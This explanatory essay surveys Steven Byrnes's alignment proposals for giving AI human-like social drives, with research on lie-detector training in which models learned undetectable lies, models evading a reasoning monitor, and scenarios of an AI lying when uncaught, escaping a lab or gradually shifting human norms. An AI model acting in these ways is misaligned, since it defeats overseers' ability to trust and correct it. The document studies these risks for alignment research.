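Here xᵢ is 1 when pattern i is active and 0 when it isn't, wᵢ is the strength of that pattern's connection, p is the prediction, y is the detector's report (1 or 0) and α is the learning rate.

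Suppose α is 0.3 and every connection starts at 0. A child sees a spider in the basement, so the connections from the patterns for "spider" and "basement" both rise to 0.3. Next she looks round the basement and there is no spider. The predictor's output was 0.3 but the correct value was 0, so the "basement" connection falls to 0.21. Then she sees a spider in the garden, and the "spider" connection rises to 0.51 while the "garden" connection rises to 0.21. After three experiences the predictor responds mainly to the pattern for spiders, even though nobody labeled that pattern.

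When her brother says there's a spider behind her, the word activates the same pattern. The predictor's output goes to the brainstem, which reacts as if the detector had fired. In a comment on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes adds that seeing a real spider generally produces a stronger reaction than expecting one.

The predictor would learn false associations if it learned all the time. Someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs past might come to find Taylor Swift alarming. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider, which interrupts the daydream. He also thinks this predictor learns only while the person is attending to what she sees, so during a daydream it still makes predictions but its connections don't change.

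### Reading somebody else's feelings

The "thinking of a person" signal described earlier arises in the same way, with face and voice detectors supplying the label.

Feelings are harder, because Carol's brain has no simple detector for what Doris feels about a new jacket. Byrnes suggests that the brain gets its training labels from its own body. Whenever Carol is pleased, her hypothalamus registers it, and a predictor learns which patterns in her cortex go with pleasure. Those patterns normally describe Carol's own state. But Byrnes proposes that when Doris turns to face her, Carol's attention shifts from her own body to Doris for a fraction of a second. If the pattern for pleasure is active at that moment, it is because Doris looks pleased, and the predictor signals pleasure just as it would if Carol were pleased. The hypothalamus then receives "thinking of a person" and "pleasure" together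 and can treat the combination as "that person is pleased", which is the input to the reward circuit described earlier.

The predictor must not learn during that moment, because its training signal would be Carol's own mood. If she were sad while Doris smiled, the predictor would start to unlearn how to recognize pleasure.

A brain also needs to distinguish its own reaction to someone from that person's feelings. Byrnes imagines an employee who finds her tyrannical boss's visits stressful. One predictor uses sights and sounds, and makes her tense when she sees him coming. The other uses her concepts of feelings and estimates whether he is tense.

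### The spider behind you

Although the value function also generalises, Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that it can't replace a predictor in front of the reward function. An agent that has learned that seeing spiders is bad should also dislike the thought of a spider behind it, since the two situations have so much in common, but he says this dislike won't last.

Suppose the reward is −1 whenever a spider is in view and 0 otherwise. The agent's value function gives "spider in view" a value of about −1. Because the two situations overlap, it initially gives "spider nearby but out of view" a value of −0.6. But the reward function returns 0 whenever the agent is in the second situation. If each such experience moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards 0, ten of them bring it to about −0.06. The agent learns to tell the situations apart and stops worrying about spiders it can't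 see, so it could respond to seeing a spider by closing its eyes.

If the predictor's output feeds into the reward, the thought of the hidden spider produces an output of 0.6 and the agent receives a reward of −0.6. Its value function predicted −0.6, so there is no error to correct. The agent keeps avoiding hidden spiders for as long as the predictor keeps responding to them. Byrnes calls this generalisation "upstream" of the reward. He adds that it can spread from doing something to merely having the idea of doing it, which is one way a reward can come to depend on thoughts.

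Putting the predictor there helps only if it doesn't unlearn in the same way. Its output would fade if it received a label of 0 every time the agent thought of a spider without seeing one, which is why its learning pauses at those times. Byrnes says that the part of the brain that recognises people updates only when the senses pick up a person. Taken literally, that can't be quite right, because a predictor trained only on cases with a person could be correct every time by always predicting one. It also needs counter-examples, such as when the child looks round the empty basement. Byrnes acknowledges that his account is oversimplified. His description of the spider predictor avoids this problem, because that predictor learns whenever its owner is attending to what she sees.

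People seem to care about others they will never see. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being offering his wife a small bubble tea if he vaporises a distant planet of happy aliens, with nobody ever finding out. He would refuse, even if the aliens had no faces and talked in gurgles, so that meeting them would trigger none of his inborn detectors. He thinks he cares because his concept of a suffering alien overlaps with his concept of a suffering person, and the thought itself brings a negative reward. An agent with a behaviour-only reward would lose nothing by accepting, and a series of such offers would teach it to accept them.

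### What an artificial agent would need

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) imagines that somebody has built a brain-like AGI, finds it ruthless, and asks him what reward function to write. He thinks the designers would need to find and label the AGI's concepts of human emotions, so that code outside the learned model could use them, to give it anything like Sympathy Reward or Approval Reward. They would also have to make sure that the agent applied those concepts when it thought about people, and that those thoughts triggered a reward.

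He sees three ways to get the labelled concepts. Designers could copy the brain by giving the agent emotions of its own and letting a predictor learn from them, as Carol's does. They could instead have the agent watch a lot of video of people, so that it learns concepts of emotions to predict what people will do. The designers would then search its network for those concepts and label them by hand, which is a task for interpretability research, the study of what the patterns inside a network represent. Or they could write that part of the agent's model by hand.

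Byrnes suspects that writing the emotion concepts by hand doesn't make sense. A list of emotions is easy to write, but the concept of embarrassment is useful only if it connects to blushing, to silences and to what happened at last year's party, and those connections have to be learned. He leans towards finding the concepts in a trained network. All three routes would be easier with a detailed theory of human emotions and moods, but no such theory exists, and he doesn't know how to get one soon. A complete wiring diagram of a human brain might provide one, though interpreting the diagram would take a great deal of work. He isn't sure whether the fragments of a theory researchers have now would be good enough.

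He can think of only one plausible way to get the agent to use the concepts, which is to copy how the brain does it. The agent would have detectors for faces and speech, which ordinary machine learning can already provide, and it would receive some reward just for paying attention to people. When a detector fired, the designers would know that the agent was thinking about a person and could read off what it thought that person was feeling.

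Byrnes suggests that watching videos could be enough for Sympathy Reward but not for Approval Reward, presumably because the people in a video aren't thinking about the agent. Approval would have to come from live conversation, in which somebody asks the agent to solve a problem, it does so, and the person says "great!" The designers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval counts. Byrnes contrasts this with parents, who can't stop their teenagers from coming to admire bad people.

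That control is limited because a classifier that picks out a sensible and honest person still can't select which of her reactions the agent learns from, and she will sometimes be pleased by a wrong answer. Byrnes has the same worry about flattery and sneakiness. He would still include live approval, partly because the agent is supposed to share its findings with real people, and partly because he thinks wanting their approval brings some respect for democratic fairness. He describes the result as a messy balance between motives.

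The plan also depends on the labels being right. If the designers mistook the agent's concept of politeness for its concept of pleasure, the agent would be rewarded whenever someone thanked it politely, even if that person was unhappy. Designers could test for this by showing the agent people who are polite but miserable and people who are rude but delighted, then checking which group the labelled pattern responds to. Labels for feelings that people rarely show would be harder to test.

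### Caring about too few beings or too many

If the signal for "thinking of a person" doesn't fire for some people, the agent will be as indifferent to them as most humans are to bacteria. The signal could also fire for objects that feel nothing, such as teddy bears, and the agent may then devote resources to their welfare that could have helped beings that can feel.

According to the *Notes*, human detectors seem to generalise reliably to family members and reliably not to bacteria, with a lot of variation in between. Some people care about flies. Someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or finding that her friends all do. Byrnes speculates that until some time around 1300–800 BC, adults in the Near East generally reacted to realistic images as if they were alive. That would help explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed statues and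 took them to visit other statues.

Moving the signal's threshold can't fix both errors at once. Suppose the signal is 0.95 for a person in the room, 0.6 for a teddy bear and 0.3 for a person who appears only as a row in a spreadsheet. A threshold of 0.7 excludes both the bear and the person in the spreadsheet, while a threshold of 0.2 includes both. An AI that works mainly with text and figures would encounter most of the people it affects through records like this. Its designers would need to train the signal on descriptions of people as well as on faces and voices, but there is no simple detector to label the descriptions.

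Training on video adds another complication. The agent would learn sympathy from images, so it would also need to learn that a photograph of a crying child matters only because of the child.

Byrnes is inclined to tune the agent to care about people and not about animals, so that it would protect animals only as far as people wanted it to. He notes that people mostly do want animals treated well when they don't have to give anything up. That condition matters because the animals people treat worst are often the ones that would be expensive to treat better. The agent would therefore share the limits of its users' concern for animals. The alternative is to let the agent's own concepts determine which creatures it sympathizes with. It might then protect animals that people neglect, but nobody could predict how far its concern would extend.

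### Training on a language model's activations

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI to try this on, but researchers can already read some information from inside a language model. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and a small classifier called a probe can learn to extract information from them. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a probe predicted whether a model's next answer would be correct.

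Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a probe that detects lies is used in training. They assembled about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI system whether anything unusual has happened with the company's app. The system's records show that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer reports this, and the deceptive one says that everything has been normal.

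Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on the activations of a language model from Meta's Llama family, using 5% of the examples. They then simulated human raters who like a pleasant lie unless the detector exposes it. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance that a rater prefers a lie worth R to the truth is

P = e^R / (e^R + e¹)

By this formula, an undetected lie wins about 73% of the time and a detected one 12%, though Cundy and Gleave give 5% for detected lies.

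They trained models on these ratings with two algorithms. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. With DPO, it learns from the fixed pairs of answers and never tries out its own. Three of the resulting models show the range of outcomes:

| Algorithm | Lies that the detector caught during rating | Trained model's answers that were lies |
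|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Models trained with GRPO switched quite suddenly from honesty to deception when the detector's catch rate fell below about 70% to 75%. With DPO, the share of lies rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates.

The expected reward for lying helps explain the sudden switch. An undetected lie earns 2, a detected lie earns −1, and the truth earns 1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie picked at random earns an average of 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, which beats the truth only when t is below a third. At a detection rate of 57%, a random lie earns just 0.29, so lying indiscriminately would have been a mistake. The model that lied 93% of the time must have learned which lies would escape detection, and nearly all of its lies did score below the detector's threshold. Like the agent that obeys only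 when somebody is watching, it benefited from telling safe breaches from risky ones. GRPO made this possible to learn by sampling several answers and reinforcing those that scored well.

The KL penalty described earlier, which discourages departures from an honest reference model, made a large difference when the detector was mediocre. At a catch rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while under a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a catch rate of about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave think this is because so few lies escaped detection that the network scoring the answers never learned that undetected lies were rewarded. Honesty that depends on this gap in the network's training is fragile. When the researchers used a scoring network with access to the true rewards, GRPO generally produced more deception at the same catch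 rate.

Larger models might do better, because lie detectors get more accurate as models grow, or worse, because larger scoring networks would need fewer examples to learn that some lies are rewarded. The experiment used one set of questions and fairly small models that already had training in honesty, and its raters followed a formula. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training. Even the evasive models remained distinguishable from honest ones, and a stricter threshold would have caught many of their lies but also flagged some true answers.

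For Byrnes's proposal, the experiment has an important limitation. The lie detector used the activations of the original model as it processed an answer, not those of the model being trained. Given the same question and answer, it returned the same verdict whatever the trained model had been "thinking". By the definitions used here, that is still a behaviour-only reward, even though it was computed from a network's internals. The trained model could gain only by changing its words. A reward that depended on the trained model's own activations would prevent some evasion through wording, but would let the model evade detection by changing its thoughts.

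Cundy and Gleave mention two related but contrasting results. Papadatos and Freedman reduced flattery by using a probe for it to help choose among several candidate answers. Baker and colleagues penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning, and the model learned to write reasoning that did not set off the monitor. Choosing among finished answers gives a model little opportunity to adapt, whereas Baker and colleagues trained the model directly against the monitor.

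Some researchers have since tied the reward more closely to the learner's internals. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) addresses a version of the detection problem in which two different processes inside a model can produce the same text, so a reward that depends on the text can't treat them differently. It uses a small reward network, with about 46 million adjustable numbers, to score a model's reasoning from its attention (which parts of the text the model draws on at each step). That score then adjusts the ordinary reward for getting the task right. The method aims to improve reasoning, so its success wouldn't show that it produces honesty. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes using interpretability to supervise open-ended tasks, for which a simple test of success is hard to write.

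A probe can also help with training without being part of the reward. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a probe predicts from the model's activations how well the model will do on a question. The training program compares the actual reward with this prediction, so the probe serves as a value function. The model writes two answers to each question, and the prediction for one answer comes from the activations behind the other, because a prediction that depended on the answer it helps to judge would distort training. The model gains nothing in the long run by fooling such a probe, because a separate check still decides the reward. Approval Reward can't work like this, because the agent's belief about another person's feelings determines it.

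### Whether the reader should go on learning

Designers who feed a thought-reader's output to the reward function have to decide whether the thought-reader should keep learning while the agent is in use, and Byrnes thinks both options are bad.

Suppose a reader scores the honesty of an agent's plans from 0 to 1, and learns from people's labels of what the agent says. These people consistently mislabel misleading statements as honest if they are literally true. At first the reader gives a misleading plan 0.2, because it resembles lying. Each time people approve such a statement, the score moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. After 20 approvals it is 0.90, and the agent receives almost the full reward for honesty when it plans to mislead someone.

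Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. Training shapes an agent's desires to fit the reward more and more closely, until they fit its errors too. In his extreme example, an agent whose reward depends on human feedback kidnaps people's families to make sure the feedback is good. New technology makes such errors more likely because it creates situations that nobody considered when choosing the labels.

If the designers instead stop the updates early, which Byrnes calls under-sculpting, the misleading plan keeps its score of 0.2. But the agent keeps learning, and its concepts change. It may have started with a single pattern for "the customer will believe something false" and split it into several after a year of dealing with companies, other AIs and inattentive people. The reader still responds to the old pattern, so it may miss most forms of deception, or penalise harmless remarks that activate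 what is left of that pattern. A lot then depends on what the reader happened to have learned when the updates stopped.

Goslings show both the appeal and the danger of having a predictor stop learning. They learn what their mother looks like between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follow her. Byrnes suggests that a predictor in the gosling's brain learns only during those hours. This works well if the mother is there, but goslings that see a boot instead may follow the boot.

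He thinks halting all updates at a fixed time is too crude, and would rather pause particular kinds of learning in particular situations. In his account of how people recognise others, for example, the predictor learns in the presence of actual people and keeps its conclusions when they are gone. For a while he suspected that the pauses made people kind, but he withdraws this in the *Notes*, because pausing a predictor preserves whatever it has learned, which can just as well be a phobia. The aliens in his example are protected because the reward depends on how he believes they feel.

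Cundy and Gleave's detector avoided changes of meaning by using a frozen copy of the model. If the agent keeps learning, though, a frozen copy would gradually become unable to interpret what the agent says. Designers could periodically make a new copy and train a new detector on it, but they would then need new labels, which could contain mistakes.

Designers face a similar choice about values themselves. Locking in the judgement that torture is bad rules out some moral progress and relies on a concept of torture that may fit badly in a world with new kinds of minds. But if designers lock in nothing, they can't predict what the agent will want after its understanding changes.

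Byrnes leans towards continued updating in both cases, mainly because human societies already live that way. He hopes that an agent with good values would foresee harmful changes and act to preserve what it cares about. This relies heavily on the agent's early training, because the agent would protect whatever values it had at the time, including any it learned from mistaken labels. He also thinks the problem would be milder for an agent that only studied questions and discussed them with people, since some of the upheaval from new technology would come later. But even that agent could change its concepts drastically just by thinking about philosophy.

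## Whether norm-following lasts when nobody can check

A father can praise his daughter for sharing her toys only while he is in the room. If she learned as an ordinary reward-trained agent does, she would stop sharing soon after he left, because sharing would no longer bring her any reward. Many children keep sharing, so something must replace the praise, perhaps praise they have learned to give themselves.

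### Praise that outlasts the person who gave it

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built an agent that does this. It lives in a grid of five squares by five, with one green square and three obstacles in random places. It can turn on the spot or move forward, and each move forward costs it 0.045. A caregiver gives it 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square. The agent's total reward is

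U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

R_e is the reward from the environment, which in this case is only a penalty for moving. R_s is the caregiver's reward, and R_i is the agent's own prediction of what that reward would be. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent, so the prediction replaces her reward as soon as she leaves.

A second neural network predicts the caregiver's rewards. While she is present, the agent stores the rewards she gives, and training reduces the squared difference between R_s and R_i. Since most moves earn no praise, the network could achieve a low error by always predicting zero, so the researchers balanced large and small rewards in each training batch.

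The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. An agent without the second network soon stopped going to the green square. A trip of four squares had been worth 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22, but without the caregiver it was worth −0.18, so the agent did better by staying where it was. The agent with the internal reward kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had never left.

The internal reward also helped the agent learn in harder grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle, removed the caregiver, and let them practise with five obstacles for another 6,000 episodes. These agents did better than agents that stopped learning when the caregiver left (p < 0.05). They did not differ significantly from agents that still received the caregiver's true rewards (p = 0.32), though ten runs of each kind may be too few to detect a modest difference. An arrival looks much the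 same in any grid, so the reward network can still recognise it when extra obstacles change the route the policy has to learn.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent for helping a second player. A boulder blocked that player's path to the green square, and the caregiver praised the agent when the player got there. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver left. Agents without the internal reward stopped moving the boulder, while agents with it kept helping in new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if the caregiver had praised the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, when a parent would naturally say "well done", the agent would have learned that moving boulders was the goal.

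The method failed when the agent had too little experience of the caregiver. With a twelfth of the usual data, the agent's internal reward rose after she left, but it reached fewer green squares. It was walking in loops that exploited mistakes in its own model of her. More feedback makes such mistakes rarer, and each doubling of feedback cut the model's error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner consider a learner ready for independence when the burden of one more piece of feedback would outweigh the improvement to the model. The learner can't easily judge this because it doesn't know what situations it will face.

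None of these agents had much temptation to break the norm, since the only penalty for following it was for the walking involved. Their caregiver also saw everything they did, which a real caregiver wouldn't. Suppose a stallholder gives her apprentice a reward of 0.4 for every sale that looks honest and nothing when she catches a lie, which happens one time in four. A network that can't distinguish the lies she would catch from the ones she would miss learns to predict 0.3 for a lie and 0.4 for an honest sale. If lying brings in another 0.2, the apprentice lies. A better network would predict the full 0.4 for the lies she never catches, so the internal reward would give the apprentice no reason to be honest in those cases. With an internal reward, nobody has to keep watching, but violations the caregiver failed to notice are still rewarded.

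### Pride and the sense of should

Byrnes thinks people reward themselves in a similar way, by imagining an admired person's approval. This faint reward is available at any moment, and he suspects most people are more or less addicted to it. He wouldn't be surprised if a typical person's attention turned to how they look to others 10,000 times a day, mostly without their noticing. When someone important to him compliments one of his essays, he feels an urge to reread it, and he now thinks this is because he half-imagines that person enjoying each paragraph.

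Byrnes thinks this small reward is what we call pride, and that it shapes a person's idea of who she is. Unlike a pain in the knee, the thought of oneself limping comes with a sense of how one looks to others. Thoughts about oneself therefore feel good when one is doing something that friends and idols admire. Suppose a woman likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire the outdoor life, she will see walking as what she really wants and reading as a weakness. If they admire learning, she will see them the other way round. Byrnes thinks she will not only describe herself this way but also use willpower to do the admired thing, and would take a pill to remove the other desire if she could.

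Byrnes expects Alice to feel uneasy even when she is sure that Bob will never find out what she is about to do, because the situation resembles others in which she was found out. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't escape doesn't make the anxiety go away, at least not at once. Alice's unease would give her some reason to follow a norm in private, though Byrnes adds that the effect may be very small.

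Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, explain conformity without assuming that people want approval. They begin with Adam Smith, who distinguished the desire for approval from the desire to be what people ought to approve of. Smith wrote that someone with only the first desire would want only to appear fit for society. Theriault and his co-authors add that people who break conventions are often popular, which is odd if everyone conforms in order to be liked.

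A "sense of should" is a felt obligation to do what others expect, without aiming at praise, money or any other reward. It keeps people in their seats when they need the toilet during a lecture. The proposed explanation is that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next, and wrong predictions use extra energy. When Carol does something Doris didn't expect, Doris's behaviour becomes harder for Carol to predict. Carol learns to anticipate this, and feels anxious when she is about to break an expectation. This could explain why people follow arbitrary customs that nobody enforces.

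Taken strictly, Theriault and colleagues' theory gives Carol no reason to keep a norm when nobody will ever know that she broke it, since Doris will be as predictable as before. But the anxiety is learned, so it might persist out of habit, like the fear of the spider in the box. Theriault and colleagues also set aside what they call moral obligation, where someone acts on a personal value against everybody's expectations, such as by telling a painful truth. Byrnes's account of pride is meant to cover such cases, so the two theories may partly explain different things.

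Where the two accounts overlap, experiments could distinguish them by varying approval and expectation separately. Suppose Carol's colleagues expect her to be late, as she always is, but would be delighted if she came on time. If Byrnes is right, the thought of their delight should attract her, but if the sense of should is at work, she should feel some reluctance to surprise them. Researchers could also tell participants exactly how another person will respond to a broken expectation, for example with a scripted complaint that both have read beforehand. The complaint would still express disapproval but would be predictable, so if participants no longer minded breaking the expectation, that would favour Theriault and colleagues. Enemies offer another test, because in Byrnes's scheme it is pleasant to annoy them, whereas if Theriault and colleagues are right, an unpredictable enemy should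 be especially taxing.

The difference would matter to anyone building an agent, because an agent penalized for failing to predict people could reduce the penalty by meeting their expectations, but also by keeping their lives dull and regular.

### An imagined judge

In the 2010s, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building "approval-directed" agents, which would do only what their human supervisors would want. They would not lie to a supervisor, for example, because the supervisor wouldn't want them to. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods would produce a powerful agent of this kind. But in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he argues that human pride already works in much the same way.

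He builds on a comparison by another researcher, Abram Demski. An agent that tries to get a good evaluation from a person will deceive or brainwash them if that is the easiest way to get one. An agent that instead scores each plan by what the person, as they are now, would think of it will give the brainwashing plan a low score, because the person would hate it.

Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who takes pride in his honesty because he greatly admires Hugh and believes Hugh prizes honesty. Suppose Alex has made a mistake that he could admit or cover up. To use invented numbers, Hugh's opinion of him will be 0.3 if he admits it and 0.8 if the cover-up works, since Hugh will then think there was no mistake. Somebody who cared only about Hugh's future opinion would cover it up. But Alex also imagines a Hugh who knows about the plan, because Alex does, and is appalled by it. If that reaction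 is worth −0.8 to Alex now, he has a strong reason to admit the mistake, even if he is certain the real Hugh would never find out. Byrnes allows that other considerations may outweigh this reason.

Hugh needn't be alive or even real. Byrnes says that people can be moved by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them, so a person who wants its approval has nobody to manipulate.

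Demski had raised two difficulties for artificial agents, and both apply to Alex. First, a supervisor can't inspect the millions of plans an agent considers, so the agent needs a learned substitute for him, which may misrepresent his judgment. Second, the substitute is limited to what the supervisor knows. If the agent is inventing a technology that he has never heard of, it can't find out whether the design is any good by imagining his reaction. Byrnes replies to the second point that a physicist may let Jesus's imagined approval guide how she works, though Jesus never assessed a theory in physics. This works for faults that anyone can recognise, like faking a result, but not for dangers that one has to understand the technology to see.

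A commenter on the essay raised the first difficulty again, asking what would correct an imagined judge whose approval drifted away from what is actually good. The commenter also couldn't think of anyone working in philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the approval of a fictional or historical figure. People in those fields mostly seemed to want the approval of living people.

Byrnes answered that he collects cases of what human brains can do in order to understand how motivation works, not to offer a plan. The Wright brothers similarly studied soaring birds without building an aeroplane that looked like a bird. A few cases are enough for understanding motivation in this way. He believes that some people sometimes act on their self-image when they are confident nobody will find out, or when they expect those they care about most to despise them for it.

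This shows at most that such a motive is possible, which doesn't answer the objection. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's badly trained agent is a small example of what the commenter feared. It walked in circles to please an imagined caregiver, and nobody corrected its picture of her. A person can go wrong more subtly by gradually persuading himself that Hugh would understand. While Hugh is alive, he can correct Alex, though Alex can also fool him. After Hugh dies, Alex can no longer fool him, but must rely on what Hugh left behind and on other people who knew him.

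### A motive without a threat

An AI far more capable than people might be able to break norms without ever being caught. Byrnes has gone back and forth on whether such an AI would still follow them, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he argues both sides as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist starts with what keeps Byrnes honest. When Byrnes feels tempted to say something untrue, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. He can picture this because getting caught is at least conceivable. A superintelligent AI could find lies so unlikely to be discovered that imagining getting caught would make no sense, and then nothing would stop it from lying. If it also wanted people to admire it, it could brainwash them into doing so, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more than any human now can. In the pessimist's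 view, the desire for approval produces cooperation only among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame each other.

The optimist asks Byrnes to look more closely at what bothers him. Byrnes dislikes the idea of being caught in a lie, even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is confident that he's right, he is hardly troubled by contradicting someone in public, though he knows it will annoy them and lower their opinion of him. So he is moved less by fear of disapproval than by pride in being honest and correct, and he dislikes falling short even in private. This is a desire about his own conduct, of the kind that stops an honest person from telling one lie to prevent five.

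One man's introspection is weak evidence, as Byrnes would probably agree, since he says that his experience may be untypical. But the distinction itself is sound. In the first section's example, breaking a norm gained the agent 1 and detection cost it 10, so a breach was worth 1 − 10p on average. Let c be the discomfort of acting against one's own self-image. The breach is then worth

1 − 10p − c

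With c = 1.5, this comes to −0.6 when the chance of detection is 0.01 and −0.5 when it is zero, so the agent follows the norm in both cases.

Power still matters, because it raises the gain from a breach as well as lowering the risk. If a breach would gain the agent 100, a c of 1.5 makes almost no difference. People seldom find out how large their own c is, because few get the chance to gain something as large as control of a country. An AI might get such a chance often, so its designers would need a c that grew with the seriousness of the breach.

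Another question is whether c would last. The pessimist thinks that pride needs occasional contact with real approval and shame, and points out that people often go wrong in isolation or when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist wonders whether this need comes from a setting that designers could change in an AI. The pessimist doubts it, because a learned reaction can wear away if the AI keeps updating it, and any mistakes in it will remain if the AI stops.

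The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, as an example of a powerful man who stayed sane and humble. The choice is contested because his government held some political opponents for years without trial.

An experiment could test the two views on ordinary people. Researchers could first measure how central honesty is to each participant's self-image. They would then let participants divide money between themselves and a group of followers, giving some participants more followers and more ways to enrich themselves. If power made everyone greedier, including the people who took most pride in their honesty, that would support the pessimist. If it mainly affected people who saw honesty as a minor matter, pride might be able to sustain norm-following, as Byrnes hopes.

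Neither result would reveal much about extreme power. A participant who controls a few people's payments for an hour has far less power than a dictator, and researchers can see what she does. Real rulers are hard to learn from too, because people who want power are more likely to get it, so a cruel ruler may have been cruel before he gained power. A sufficiently capable AI might depend on nobody, and there is no human case to compare it with, because even a dictator depends on guards and officials who might turn on him.

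Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can survive a large imbalance of power but don't arise automatically. He also warns against mistaking caution for kindness, because a ruthless AI that is merely afraid of getting caught will wait until it has a very good plan.

### Offers that get worse every day

Byrnes's story about refusing to kill distant aliens for a cup of bubble tea was originally about how a desire changes with experience. In the full version, from his *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), the supernatural being starts with a reasonable offer. If Byrnes presses a button, an alien he will never meet gets an annoying speck of dust in its eye, and 100,000 people are spared HIV. He presses it, and nobody will ever know. The being comes back every day with a worse bargain, and by the tenth day it is offering him the bubble tea in exchange for killing a planet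 of aliens.

Byrnes compares this with an AI in a laboratory that breaks a small rule, isn't caught, and benefits. It tries something slightly worse and benefits again. By the time it gets a chance to copy itself onto the internet and gather resources, it has learned from long experience that undetected rule-breaking is a good idea. Byrnes pressed a harmful button on the first day and benefited, so one might expect him to move on to worse acts in the same way.

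In 2025 he gave two reasons why he wouldn't. The thought of the aliens suffering feels bad to him whether or not anyone finds out. He thought another part of the explanation was that he doesn't unlearn compassion for those who are absent, because the part of his brain that recognises others stops learning when nobody is there. In the 2026 *Notes* he stands by what he wrote but says he overemphasised the link between paused learning and kindness. The first reason protects the aliens, because his reward depends on whether he believes they are happy.

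An AI whose learning stopped at the right time might still be indifferent to the aliens if it had never cared about them. Its designer should therefore try to build in a reward that responds to the AI's own beliefs about what it is doing to others.

But the example is about compassion and doesn't carry over to every norm. Nobody suffers if a seller takes off his hat in an empty market, or if someone breaks a promise to a friend who has died. To follow norms like these in private, an agent would need a reward closer to Alex's pride than to sympathy for aliens, one that responded to beliefs about its own conduct, such as "I am breaking my word".

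A commenter on the essay doubted that human compassion is so dependable. For most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, though many people saw slaves suffer every day. Most people today eat meat despite the harm to animals. The commenter thinks that concern for distant strangers comes largely from culture, including from philosophers who reasoned their way to it, and that people began to feel it only after long exposure to the idea. If so, Byrnes's refusal depends a good deal on when and where he grew up, and an AI with the same inborn drives but a different upbringing might accept the tea.

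### An agent that changes the norms

An agent that sincerely keeps every norm could still get what it wants by changing the norms. Suppose it has a strong Sympathy Reward and wants everyone to be as happy as possible. The quickest way might be to drug them, but people strongly disapprove of drugging someone without consent. So the agent doesn't drug anyone, but it talks to people about mood and medicine, and over the years they become a little more relaxed about consent. Byrnes's pessimist compares this to a well-known AI safety problem called the nearest unblocked strategy, in which designers forbid one harmful plan and the agent chooses the most similar plan they forgot to forbid. Here the limits are the agent's own scruples, which don't rule out gradually changing people's views.

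The optimist replies that this assumes the agent would apply its scruples unintelligently. An agent that respected people's choices would notice that it was steadily shifting their opinions, and would dislike doing so. The pessimist answers that such a shift can happen without anyone intending it, since human customs have changed enormously over the centuries, mostly without anyone planning it. The optimist responds that this happened because no one was in charge, whereas a single powerful AI could see where things were heading.

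An agent can move a norm a long way without ever going far beyond what people currently accept. Suppose a scale runs from 0, where nobody may alter another person's mood without consent, to 100, where anyone may, and the norm starts at 0. Every year the agent does something 2 points beyond the current norm, people get used to it, and the norm moves by 2. The agent has an imagined judge who objects to anything more than 5 points beyond the current norm. The judge never objects, and after fifty years the norm has reached 100. A judge who measured from the original norm would object in the third year, when the agent went 6 points beyond it. But a judge who kept to the standards of 1700 would also have objected to abolishing slavery.

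The optimist answers that a judge who looked at the whole fifty-year plan would condemn it at once. This seems right for an agent that has such a plan. It is less convincing if the agent takes every step for a local reason, such as pleasing the person it is talking to. That agent might be able to forecast the result, but it would also have to care about the forecast. The pessimist complains that the optimist first called the agent's virtues safe because they concern how it acts and not how the world turns out, and now needs them to concern the distant future as well.

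Byrnes's optimist replies that a person can care about the story of their life, including what kind of influence they have had on the world. That story can include both behaving decently today and leaving a good future behind. The pessimist points out that these two aims will still conflict at times, and that nothing guarantees which will take priority.

The optimist then argues that some intermediate strength of Sympathy Reward should be useful without taking over, since an overwhelming one would make the agent pursue happiness at any cost and one near zero would have no effect. Byrnes's pessimist accepts this but notes that the argument isn't airtight, and a small example shows why. Suppose that respecting people's choices scores 10 for pride and 0 for happiness, that drugging everyone scores 0 for pride and 100 for happiness, and that a compromise scores 8 and 30. If happiness has a weight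 of 0.1 relative to pride, the first two plans are worth 10 each and the compromise is worth 11, so the agent compromises, as it does for any weight between about 0.07 and 0.11. But if the compromise scores only 10 for happiness, no weight makes the agent choose it. As the weight rises past 0.1, the agent switches directly from respecting people's choices to drugging them.

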